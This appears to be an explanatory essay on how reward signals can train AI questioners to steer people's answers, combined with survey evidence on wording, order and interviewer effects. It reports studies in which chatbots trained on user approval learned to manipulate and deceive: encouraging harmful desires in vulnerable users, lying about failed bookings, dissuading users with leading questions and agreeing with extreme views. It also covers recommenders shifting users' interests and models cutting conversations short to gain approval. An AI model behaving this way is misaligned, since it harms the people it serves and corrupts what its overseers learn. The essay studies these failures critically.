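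The average reward grows with p, so training that raises it pushes p towards 1. The system needs no concept of a leading question, as long as it sometimes tries one. This happens only if the same reward trains both the predictions and the choice of question. If the hospital fixed the wording and trained only the predictions, the system could not gain by steering.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey research on predictions that influence what they predict. They separate the two ways a new system can reduce its errors:

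R(θ, D(θ)) = R(θ, D(φ)) + [R(θ, D(θ)) − R(θ, D(φ))]

φ is the current system, θ is the new one, D is the answers people give when a particular system is in use, and R is the share of wrong predictions. In the example, φ asks the neutral question, while θ asks the leading one and always predicts "yes". On answers to the neutral question, θ would be wrong half the time, which is no better than before. On answers to its own leading question, it is wrong 20% of the time, so 0.2 = 0.5 + (0.2 − 0.5). The first term on the right measures how well the system has learned about people as they are, and the bracket measures steering, which accounts for the whole improvement. *Performative Power* (2022) points out that the same distinction applies to objectives other than prediction.

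Clearer questions also make answers easier to predict, so more predictable answers do not always mean that a system is steering. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) reworded questions so that answers would fit the learner's model of how people answer. They taught participants the scoring rules of a delivery game, then asked them to compare two routes. One group read "Which path do you prefer?" Another read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to make them count only the points earned along each route. With nine people per group, the second wording made answers fit the intended model slightly but significantly better. The learner also more often recovered scoring rules that led to near-optimal play.

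In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to fit one response model significantly shifted answers towards another. The hospital has no true scoring rules to check against, so it could see only whether its predictions had improved.

### When the training method matters

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as changes that a system causes in its own incoming data. Its example is a news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks. The recommender can improve its predictions by modeling its users more accurately, by changing their interests, or by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. A questioner could likewise drive away undecided respondents with boring or annoying questions.

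A system does not always act on such an incentive. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the system would not learn to pursue it even with ample training, and revealed if it would. In one test, a system had to predict two random numbers that were each zero on average, so zero was the best guess for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict next time. The system almost never exploited this under ordinary training, which corrected it after each prediction.

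The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners now often made a worse prediction to get an easier task later, although the performance measure had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy but also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that seeing an article increases interest in its topic, so some shift was inevitable, and the training method affected only its speed and extent.

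To fix this, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

If a hospital rewarded each question separately, it could hide from the model the incentive to influence later answers. If it then compared several versions of the model over whole sessions and kept the best, it could reveal that incentive again. Neither method would remove the incentive to ask the leading question in the worked example, because that question is rewarded immediately.

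Krueger and colleagues generally favor removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences over rewarding it for keeping those preferences the same, because good arguments also change people's minds.

### What other rewards favour

The hospital could instead reward the system for predicting how people later answer a neutral question from a different interviewer. If people have firm views, their answer to a neutral question from the system predicts the later answer perfectly. Their answer to the leading question reveals nothing about their views, so predictions based on it are right half the time.

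This reward is less reliable when people are still forming their views. Suppose someone's answers to two neutral questions match only 70% of the time. If the leading question has a lasting effect, so that 80% of people still say yes later, it again earns a higher reward than the neutral question.

| Reward | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the immediate answer | 50% | 80% |
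| Predicting a later answer, firm views | 100% | 50% |
| Predicting a later answer, views still forming | 70% | 80% |

Rewarding a model for user satisfaction favours questions that people enjoy, including ones that flatter them or assume they are right. It can also favour asking fewer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reward on users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart emoji to a reply, then trained the chatbot on that prediction together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline.

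The model became more cheerful, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, probably because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which shows that training on real users' approval can teach a model to ask fewer questions. Most of these questions were probably offers of further help, the example the researchers give, so the result does not show what would happen to questions about values.

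Rewarding a model for its completion rate favours short, easy sessions. Suppose 95 out of 100 people finish a set of obvious comparisons, while only 70 finish a set of hard dilemmas. This reward favours the obvious comparisons, even if they reveal almost nothing about people's values. It can also favour questions that make undecided people feel they have given a good answer.

Developers have good reasons to make questions easy to answer. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) describes rewards for asking low-effort questions that suit each user's preferences. Some of its simulated users accept only multiple-choice questions, and others want no questions at all. A hospital that used such rewards to train a model to ask about moral views would learn least about the people who dislike questions.

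Success on the final task can favour either kind of question, depending on how developers define success. If the hospital measures success by people's approval of the final ranking, the system can gain by making them want a ranking that is easy to produce, as described in the last section. If the hospital instead compares the ranking with a target chosen before the conversation, a question that distorts people's answers will usually lower the system's score.

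### How developers train models to ask questions

Most research on training models to ask questions uses a target of this second kind. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model, the Questioner, to ask open questions like those GPT-4 asked in GATE. The Questioner received an everyday request, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and held conversations of up to three turns. A second model, the Roleplayer, answered as a fictional person whose description the Questioner could not see. A third model, the Oracle (GPT-4), saw the description and wrote an ideal personalised reply before the conversation began.

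For each combination of person and request, the researchers simulated ten conversations and kept the one that made the Oracle's reply most probable according to the original Questioner. They trained the Questioner on the kept conversations and repeated the process. They also trained it on its own final replies, because otherwise it lost the ability to answer and only asked more questions.

This reward gives the Questioner little reason to steer. If a leading question made a fictional vegetarian ask for a meat lasagne, the Oracle's vegetarian recipe would become less probable and the reward would fall. But the reward depends on what the Oracle treats as relevant. GPT-4 advised Zara, a fictional astrophysicist with a job interview, to find a routine that relaxes her the way sailing does. A Questioner could therefore get a higher reward by finding out that Zara sails, even if she thought her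 hobby had nothing to do with the interview.

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 chose the trained model's replies over the original's on 72% of tasks. Part of this improvement seems to come from the trained model making better use of the answers. When the original model wrote the replies after the trained model's conversations, the win rate reached only 57%, then fell to 50% in the third round. With different Roleplayers, the trained model's best win rates were 65% and 62%. GPT-4 both wrote the ideal replies and judged the comparisons, so its own preferences may have influenced the results.

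Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded individual questions more directly. They trained a small model to help customer-service agents find out what a simulated customer wanted:

Reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

The goal is the customer's true request, and the researchers average the logarithms over the words and word fragments that describe it. A question earns a positive reward if the exchange makes that goal more probable. In the hospital example, with base-2 logarithms, a neutral question that raises the probability of someone's true view from 50% to 100% earns a reward of 1. The leading question leaves that probability at 50%, so it earns 0, the same as asking nothing.

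The trained model asked 1.3 questions per task instead of 4.2, and the agent completed 17.8% of its tasks, up from 14.9% before training. When the researchers instead had a language model judge how good each question was, success fell to 13.2%, which suggests that a question can look good without revealing anything useful.

A model could earn even the information reward without learning to ask good questions if the simulated customer was too helpful and revealed the goal in reply to a generic one. Deng and colleagues therefore used a strict customer who gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) also uses a strict simulated user.

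Later methods vary the reward. *TO-GATE* (2025) builds on STaR-GATE and penalises ineffective questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines the quality of the final answer with an information reward and a bonus that depends on whether the request was ambiguous. *CLEAT* (2026) describes other methods that reward a question based on the conversation that follows. With real people, such a reward could also credit a question for influencing their later answers.

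*RPS* (2026) rewards a model for getting closer to the user's true information, including what the user conceals. One of the strategies the model can choose is adversarial. This training favours accurate answers, but it also favours pressuring people to reveal things they would rather keep private.

These information rewards compare what the model learns with a correct answer the developers already have. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their reward needs the user's true goal and that real feedback may be noisy or incomplete. The hospital could use a respondent's later answers instead, but leading questions can influence those too.

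### What simulated respondents can reveal

Developers can use a simulated respondent with fixed preferences to test whether a questioner can discover them. They can run thousands of conversations, compare wordings and count the mistakes. If the respondent sometimes agrees with false suggestions, developers can also see whether the questioner learns to avoid making such suggestions.

Such a test cannot show whether the questions would change a person's values. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model plays a person who is teaching a household robot. Its instructions list the person's true preferences and tell it to stay consistent with its earlier answers. If the person has no strong preference, the model makes an arbitrary choice but tells the robot that the person is flexible. Real people often answer without admitting they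 have no opinion, and the answer may then affect what they think.

Developers could program simulated people to change their minds, but they would have to decide how easily they are swayed. The simulation could then show how a training method exploits that susceptibility, but not how common it is among real people.

Simulated people also differ from real ones in ways that matter for leading questions. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that the model is more sycophantic (eager to agree and please) than the user in real conversations, but less sycophantic than the user in simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback. A simulation could therefore exaggerate the effect of a leading question and hide the irritation it would cause real people.

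Small changes to the simulator can also change how difficult a task appears. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), instructing the simulator to use fewer polite phrases moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty category.

These differences can affect training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users and tested them on 283 people. People preferred the assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model to the original 51% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages 58% of the time. Using a larger role-playing model did not help. The study tested general assistants, but a model trained to ask value questions only with role-playing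 models could fail with real people in the same way.

### Training on the approval of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get positive feedback on their replies from simulated people designed to have exploitable weaknesses. The experiments show what an approval reward can teach a model. They don't measure how often a questioner would manipulate people, because the chatbots were not eliciting values and no real users took part.

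Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe, talked to simulated users in four environments. The researchers repeatedly collected the users' positive and negative ratings and trained the model on them. It changed its behaviour within a few rounds:

| Environment | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
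| Travel and other bookings | Hiding that the booking tool had failed | To lie about the booking or discourage it |
| Advice on a harmful action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

The advice environment comes closest to a case of constructed preferences, because its users were unsure what to do. The model greatly increased the share of users who chose the harmful action. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed the result and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

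Most real people would not approve of a therapist who encouraged drug use, so the researchers ran versions of the therapy environment in which only some users rewarded such encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful desires, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result did not depend on this clue.

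The researchers tried two main remedies. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking environment the model stopped lying about bookings and learned the subtler strategy of talking people out of them, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in such weather. With the more obvious strategy filtered out, the approval reward had taught the model to ask a leading question.

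Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples could improve a model's scores without making it less harmful to the users it targeted. The same kinds of behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Meta's later test with real users confirmed that training on approval can teach unwanted shortcuts, although it was not a replication and the shortcuts were much milder than in the simulations. The helpfulness and safety rewards may have prevented worse behaviour, and averages over a million prompts could hide behaviour aimed at a small group. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions.

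Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its reply. A model that asks people about their values, however, has the task of learning about each respondent. If its reward also depends on that person's approval, it can use what it learns to choose the questions most likely to sway them.

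## How the wording and order of questions change the answers

Training can reward leading questions only if wording changes people's answers. Survey researchers have tested this for decades by writing two versions of a question and giving each respondent one of them at random. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should hold about the same views. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

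Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a January 2003 survey in which 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Neither version is clearly neutral, because the longer one stresses the possible casualties and the shorter one leaves them out. A hospital would have the same difficulty deciding whether to mention that a patient who does not get the kidney may die.

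Some leading questions are easy to spot. YouGov gives the example of asking people whether a policy will make them poorer "because it will mean higher taxes". Others differ from a fair question by a few words. In 2005, 51% of Pew's respondents favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". Both questions described the same proposal, but the second used a word many people associate with wrongdoing.

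Changing a single verb can also change the answers. In an experiment that Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated this and other classic experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They reported a much larger effect than Rugg's, equivalent to a gap of roughly 70 percentage points. That seems too large for a change of one verb, so Rugg's 16-point gap is probably the safer guide.

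The list of possible answers also matters. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of those who were read a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy and 8% named something not on the list. Of those who answered in their own words, only 35% named the economy and 43% named something not on the list. A questioner that offers a hospital's respondents four criteria will mostly get answers about those four.

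### Gains and losses

In the best-known framing experiment, published by Tversky and Kahneman in 1981, people choose between two programs to fight a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One group reads that Program A will save 200 people, while Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group reads that 400 people will die under Program A, while Program B has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Both groups face the same choice, but people are more likely to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

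Klein and colleagues found this effect in the expected direction in 31 of their 36 samples, and no sample showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The effect was about half as large as in the original study, but it would still produce a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the two wordings if both programmes were equally popular overall. The choice is a moral one because it asks whether to risk some lives for a chance to save others. A system would conclude that the public is cautious if it asked only about lives saved, but willing to gamble if it asked only about deaths.

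*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested whether framing also affects people's choices when a chatbot asks the questions. Before making the framed choice, some of the 548 participants answered simple yes-or-no questions about their tastes, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had a demanding conversation that involved, for instance, memorising details and comparing artists whose fees and ratings the chatbot described only relative to one another.

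After the demanding conversation, the frame had a strong effect on a choice similar to the disease problem, equivalent to a shift from 32% to 68%. After the simple conversation, the effect was equivalent to a shift from 45% to 55% and was not statistically significant. The effects of a message about the environment on the choice between public transport and a car were similar. A third frame, which described the distance to a restaurant in minutes or in miles, had no significant effect after either conversation.

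Both conversations consisted of questions about preferences, so an active learner that asks one hard comparison after another might make people more easily swayed by the wording of the next question. But Pilli and Nallur did not test moral comparisons or active learning.

In a companion study with 1,100 people, describing one option as the existing arrangement led more people to choose it in two of three scenarios, whether the conversation beforehand was simple or demanding. A hospital's question could likewise lead more people to choose the current rules if it mentioned which patients those rules favour.

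### Agreeing with whatever a question proposes

Acquiescence affects any question that people can answer by agreeing. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured it with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. For each question, they randomized whether agreeing meant endorsing a claim or rejecting it. On 52 of the 53, more people endorsed the claim when that meant agreeing. For example, 64% agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new e-mails shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22% disagreed with the statement that the director had not.

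Most of the questions were about facts and rumours, but a few were closer to values. 80% agreed with the statement that presidential candidates should accept the result if they narrowly lose, but only 52% disagreed with the opposite statement, that they need not accept it.

The pattern held for all 35 questions where the two versions were unambiguous opposites, which counts against the objection that negated sentences are confusing or mean something slightly different. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the effect.

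Hill and Roberts estimate people's real views by assuming that acquiescence adds the same amount, δ, to the endorsement of one version as it subtracts from the other:

Endorsement by agreeing = true endorsement + δ

Endorsement by disagreeing = true endorsement − δ

For the FBI question, true endorsement would be (64% + 22%) / 2 = 43%, and δ would be 21 percentage points. Hill and Roberts point out that the assumption of symmetry is untested. With only one version of the question, researchers could not separate true endorsement from δ.

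The tendency was stronger among younger people, less educated people, and people with strong political views on either side, so it can create false differences between groups. If a hospital's system only asked people whether they agreed that waiting time should count more, less educated people might appear to care especially about waiting time. The same could happen with years of life if the system asked about that instead.

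According to Pew, acquiescence is stronger when an interviewer is present than when people fill in a questionnaire alone. A chatbot falls between the two. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, a 1,800-person experiment that Barari and colleagues published in *Survey Research Methods*, shows that acquiescence can also occur in a typed chat. Respondents answered questions about the most important national issue, the economy, their preferred news source and their job. One group received no follow-up questions. In the second group, the chatbot assigned each answer to a category and asked the respondent to confirm the category. In the third, it asked for more detail or a more relevant answer.

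In the second group, respondents nearly always accepted the chatbot's category. Three human coders also read a sample of 100 answers to each question and agreed with the chatbot less often:

| Question | Categories that respondents confirmed | Categories that human coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
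| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Main occupation | 92% | 78% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, though some of it could reflect the coders' mistakes, since coders have to guess what respondents meant. Another result supports the acquiescence explanation. Respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders chose it for 10–40% of answers. Respondents who rejected a category often picked a similar one, and the overall distribution of categories resembled the distributions in the other groups, so the errors were not large.

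The gap was wide for people's reasons, the closest of these topics to values. If a respondent gives a rambling answer about a kidney patient and the chatbot replies, "So waiting time matters most to you?", the respondent may say yes only to be polite. That yes would still look like confirmation from the person who knows best.

The chatbot's requests for more detail made answers about national issues and the economy more specific and better explained, but not more complete or relevant. The average session took six minutes instead of three, and the first request made people 2–3 percentage points more likely to drop out. The chatbot asked almost everyone for more detail, including people whose first answers were already good. The experiment did not test whether the requests changed people's opinions.

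### What people answered just before

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one even when the wording of both stays the same. In October 2003, Pew asked Americans whether gay and lesbian couples should be able to enter legal agreements with the same rights as marriage. Support was 37% when this question came first and 45% when it followed one about same-sex marriage. Survey researchers call this a contrast effect, because the first question makes the answers to the two questions differ more. Legal agreements may have looked like a compromise once people had considered marriage.

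Earlier questions can also bring answers closer together. After the 2008 election, 66% of respondents said that Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama. This rose to 81% among people who had just been asked what Democratic leaders should do. The share who wanted Democratic leaders to cooperate fell from 82% to 71% when the question about Republican leaders came first.

In a classic 1950 experiment, researchers asked Americans whether communist reporters should be free to work in the United States. More people said yes if they had first considered whether communist countries should admit American reporters. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with North Korea, or with another suitable country for samples outside the United States. The effect was significant in only 13 of the 36 samples, most of which had fewer than 150 people. The combined data showed a clear effect, equivalent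 to a gap of about 15 percentage points.

Either figure could be the distorted one. The first question reminded people of the principle that countries should treat each other's reporters alike, which may have led some of them to answer the second more thoughtfully. Similarly, someone who has just considered how a kidney shortage affects people with no family may answer differently about a patient with three dependents. The experiment shows that order affects people's answers, but not which order leads them to better judgments.

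Pew randomises the order of many answer options because people tend to pick options near the top of a written list and options they hear last on the telephone. Randomising spreads this effect evenly across the options but does not remove it.

An adaptive questioner cannot rely on this in the same way, because it uses each person's early answers to choose later questions. Suppose it asks about queues when a person mentions fairness and about dependents when a person mentions family, then shows everyone the same two patients. The two groups may choose differently because of their values, the questions in between, or both.

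### When "don't know" is not an option

When a question doesn't offer "don't know" as an answer, responses from people with no opinion are counted as votes. Suppose a hospital asks 100 people whether waiting time or years of life should matter most. Thirty think waiting time should, 10 think years of life should, and 60 have no view. If the hospital offers "don't know" and everyone answers honestly, it learns that most people have no opinion.

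Suppose an AI system asks 100 people a value question on which 30 favour waiting time, 10 favour the alternative and 60 are undecided. If the system forces a choice and the undecided people pick at random, the result is 60 to 40 in favour of waiting time. If it also words the question to favour waiting time, and 80% of the undecided people follow that lead, the result is 78 to 22. The 40 people with a view give the same answers in both cases.

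Even when the option is available, people may not use it, and the learner may not use their answers. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, the chatbot often proposed a category before respondents could choose "None of the above". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let participants answer "can't tell" when comparing two routes in their delivery game, but left those answers out of the analysis, which is reasonable when the aim is to fit a model of choices. For a hospital, though, a high rate of "can't tell" would be important, because it would suggest that the public has no settled view to follow.

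How people can express uncertainty also affects their answers. Pew moved its American surveys from telephone interviews to an online panel between about 2014 and 2020, and some of the larger breaks in its trends were on questions where people had volunteered "don't know" over the telephone. Replacing an older survey with an AI interviewer could cause a similar break.

### How a learner mistakes wording for values

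These effects would do less harm if a learner could recognise them. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for wording, so the learner has to attribute every effect to the person's values. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two options, and suppose the wording adds an amount b in favour of the first:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ + b)))

If the person values the options equally, Δ = 0. With b = 1, they still pick the first option 73% of the time. The learner assumes that b is zero, so it calculates

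Estimated Δ = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

In the made-up example from the first section, each year of waiting was worth 0.2 points, so the learner would treat this wording effect as equal to five years on the waiting list.

More answers make the error worse in one respect, because they make the learner surer of it:

| Number of answers | Estimated Δ | Typical 95% interval | True Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0 |
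| 100 | 1 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 0 |

The interval measures only random error, which shrinks as answers accumulate. The wording effect stays the same size.

Checking predictions against new answers would not reveal the problem if the new questions used the same wording. The learner would correctly predict that 73% of people choose the first option.

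Active learning can hide the error further. A learner designed to ask about close calls will end up choosing pairs where the answers split evenly. With b = 1, this happens when Δ = −1, so the learner scores two patients as tied when the respondent favours the second by a full point.

A second wording that favors the second option just as strongly would reveal the effect. With Δ = 0 and b = −1, only 27% pick the first option, which gives an estimate of −1. The average of this and the first wording's estimate of 1 is 0, the true value. Half the distance between the two estimates is 1, the size of the wording effect.

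The learner needs a record of which wording each person saw. Suppose the true preference is Δ = 1 and the learner pools answers to both wordings. People pick the first option 88% of the time with one wording and 50% with the other, or 69% overall, so the learner estimates Δ as 0.8. Mixing the wordings removes most of the bias but makes the preference look weaker than it is.

### Changing the question to fit the model

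Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat wording as a tool for developers. An AI system draws wrong conclusions from people's answers when they compare options in a way that does not match its model of how people respond. Developers usually improve the model, but they can also ask people to compare options the way the model describes. The researchers aim to change only how people turn their goals into answers, not the goals themselves.

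In the delivery game, each move cost a point, each coin earned one, and reaching the destination earned 50. Some pairs of routes contrasted, for example, one that collected coins with one that headed efficiently for the destination. The simplest response model adds up the points earned along each route and predicts that people will favour the route with coins. A second model, based on regret, measures how far each route departs from the best possible play and predicts that people will favour the efficient route.

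The wording here works differently from the constant b, because it changes which quantity people compare. Results depended on the setting and the target:

| Version of the game | Question | Intended comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points earned along the route | Small, significant shift as intended |
| No chance | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |
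| With chance | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |
| With chance | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Points so far plus prospects from the end of the route | No significant shift as intended, but a significant one towards regret |

The control group in each version read "Which path do you prefer?" Each group had only nine or ten people, so the experiments could easily have missed modest effects. The last row also shows that designers can misjudge how a wording will affect answers.

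Stronger interventions had clearer effects. Showing people the relevant totals for each route, or teaching them to calculate those totals, moved answers significantly towards either model. But when people learned to calculate regret in one game and then answered questions about another, their answers no longer moved towards the regret model. The researchers suspect the training tired participants out.

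Rewording a question can help the learner. In the game without chance, the learner recovered scoring rules that produced near-optimal play more often with either altered question than with the control question. In the game with chance, the fourth question helped, while the question about decision-making gave mixed results. The researchers add that even a perfect description of human choices might be too complicated to learn from efficiently, which would give developers a reason to ask for simpler comparisons. Different questions can also provide complementary information. For example, a question about outcomes can show that winning a lottery is better than losing one, while a question about decisions can show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

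This argument is convincing when people already have a goal and the question only affects how they express it. A hospital could make answers easier to model by asking "Which patient would gain more from the kidney?" instead of "Which patient should get the kidney?" But the first question leaves out fairness, promises and family duties, so the model would fit better because the question excluded part of what people value. People who construct their preferences as they answer may have no goal that is independent of the wording.

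### One interviewer for everyone

Human interviewers also influence answers, through their tone, their explanations and the follow-ups they choose. Survey researchers measure how much by comparing answers collected by different interviewers. University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* defines the share of variation that comes from interviewers as

ρ = variance between interviewers / (variance between interviewers + variance within interviewers)

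If ρ is zero, it makes no difference who asks the question. If it is larger, people who talk to the same interviewer give answers that are more alike than chance would explain, so each extra interview adds less information. The design effect measures this loss:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of interviews per interviewer. The effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by the design effect. It is the number of interviews that would give the same information if each respondent had a different interviewer.

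If answers given to the same interviewer have a correlation of ρ = 0.02 and each interviewer conducts 50 interviews, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so a survey of 10,000 people is about as informative as 5,000 independent responses. If one interviewer speaks to all 10,000, the design effect is about 201 and the effective sample size is about 50.

| ρ | Effective sample with 50 interviews per interviewer | Effective sample with one interviewer for all 10,000 |
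|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 6,711 | 99 |
| 0.02 | 5,051 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1,695 | 10 |

With a single interviewer, the effective sample cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many people take part, because more interviews average out the respondents' quirks but not the interviewer's. If half the public favours waiting time and ρ = 0.02, a typical interviewer would shift the result up or down by about 7 percentage points. For 10,000 interviews, the usual formula would give a margin of error of 1 point, but the real margin would be about 14.

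These values of ρ are realistic for people. *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects* (Schnell and Kreuter, 2003) reports that ρ averages about 0.01 in telephone surveys and seldom exceeds 0.1. Its own study used face-to-face interviews about fear of crime in 160 areas of Germany. For most questions, the interviewer accounted for more of the similarity in answers than the area did, even though people in the same neighbourhood might be expected to have similar fears.

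Schnell and Kreuter expect interviewers to influence answers more when the topic is unfamiliar or respondents have no firm answer in mind, because people then look to the interviewer for help. Earlier research they review found the strongest effects when interviewers could phrase their own follow-ups or decide how to record an answer. A chatbot that improvises questions about kidney allocation combines all these conditions.

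Even so, values of ρ measured for human interviewers may not apply to AI. A text chatbot has no accent or facial expression, and it may follow a script more consistently than a person, but it may also have habits that people lack. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) compared five interviews about politics by GPT-4 with six by students. GPT-4 and the students broke the interviewing rules at similar rates, but the students more often suggested answers, while GPT-4 more often judged what people said. It usually did so with praise, such as calling a definition of politics "quite insightful", although it had been instructed not to take a position. The study is too small to give reliable rates, but it shows how a questioner could encourage some kinds of answer without suggesting any.

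If one of a hundred human interviewers praises every mention of fairness, that interviewer will get unusual results, which a supervisor can notice. If one AI system conducts every interview and does the same, all the answers shift together. Without variance between interviewers, ρ can't be calculated, and the data look exactly like those from a public that cares more about fairness. The apparent consistency of the answers could even reassure the hospital.

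Measuring ρ for AI questioners therefore requires several of them, with respondents assigned to each at random. The questioners have to differ in ways that could affect the answers, such as the underlying model, its instructions or its style of follow-up, because copies of the same system count as one interviewer. If the questioner shifted answers by a constant amount, the shift would cancel out when the hospital compared one year's results with the next. But if the developer updated the model in between, the shift could change too, and the hospital could mistake the difference for a change in public opinion.

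## How being interviewed by an AI changes people's views

A leading question can distort someone's answer without changing their view, or it can change the view itself, so that the person gives the same answer to somebody else a week later. Most of the wording experiments in the last section recorded each answer only once, right after the question, so they cannot separate these two effects.

The two effects need different remedies. Asking a better question later can correct a distorted answer, but if the person's view has changed, their answer will accurately reflect the new view, and the hospital will have no way to recover the old one.

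Researchers can measure both effects by asking again later. Suppose the hospital randomly divides people into two groups, and an AI system interviews the first group with questions that favour waiting time. By the end, 80% of that group say waiting time should matter most. A week later, a different interviewer asks everyone the same neutral question, and 60% of the first group and 50% of the second choose waiting time.

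Changed views = 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points

Distorted answers = 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points

The second group's answers show what people would have said without the interview, including any effect of the week's news. The result depends on when the hospital asks again. If some people changed their minds during the interview but changed back within days, this calculation counts their answers as distorted.

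A new view can also be better than the old one, since a good question may remind someone of a consideration they care about. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes an AI interviewer designed to let respondents raise topics themselves, and suggests that its follow-up questions may help people refine and clarify their thoughts. Respondents wrote more than people who filled in open text fields, and were more confident about their answers. But the interview could have helped form some of the views they were confident about. Geiecke and Jaravel also cite work by Chopra and Haaland in which people's interviews with an AI about investing predicted their choices in a survey eight months later. Interviews can therefore record something lasting, but that could include views people formed while being interviewed.

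### An interviewer told not to lead

The most direct test is *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mainly at Ohio State University and the University of Houston. In December 2024, the team randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to five versions of a survey. The two fixed questions, each with seven possible answers, were whether people agreed that undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States.

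| Version | What people did on each issue |
|---|---|
| Fixed question only | Answered the fixed question |
| Fixed follow-up | Answered the fixed question, then "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| AI follow-up | Answered the fixed question, then talked to an AI interviewer |
| AI first | Talked to an AI interviewer, then answered the fixed question |
| AI only | Talked to an AI interviewer |

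The researchers told the interviewer to look for specific reasons, ask at most three follow-up questions and avoid leading questions.

People who talked to the AI first were more favourable to letting immigrants stay than people who answered the fixed question first. The difference was 0.35 points on the seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.57. A shift of this size would occur if about a third of people moved one point towards agreement. The researchers found no such shift on tariffs.

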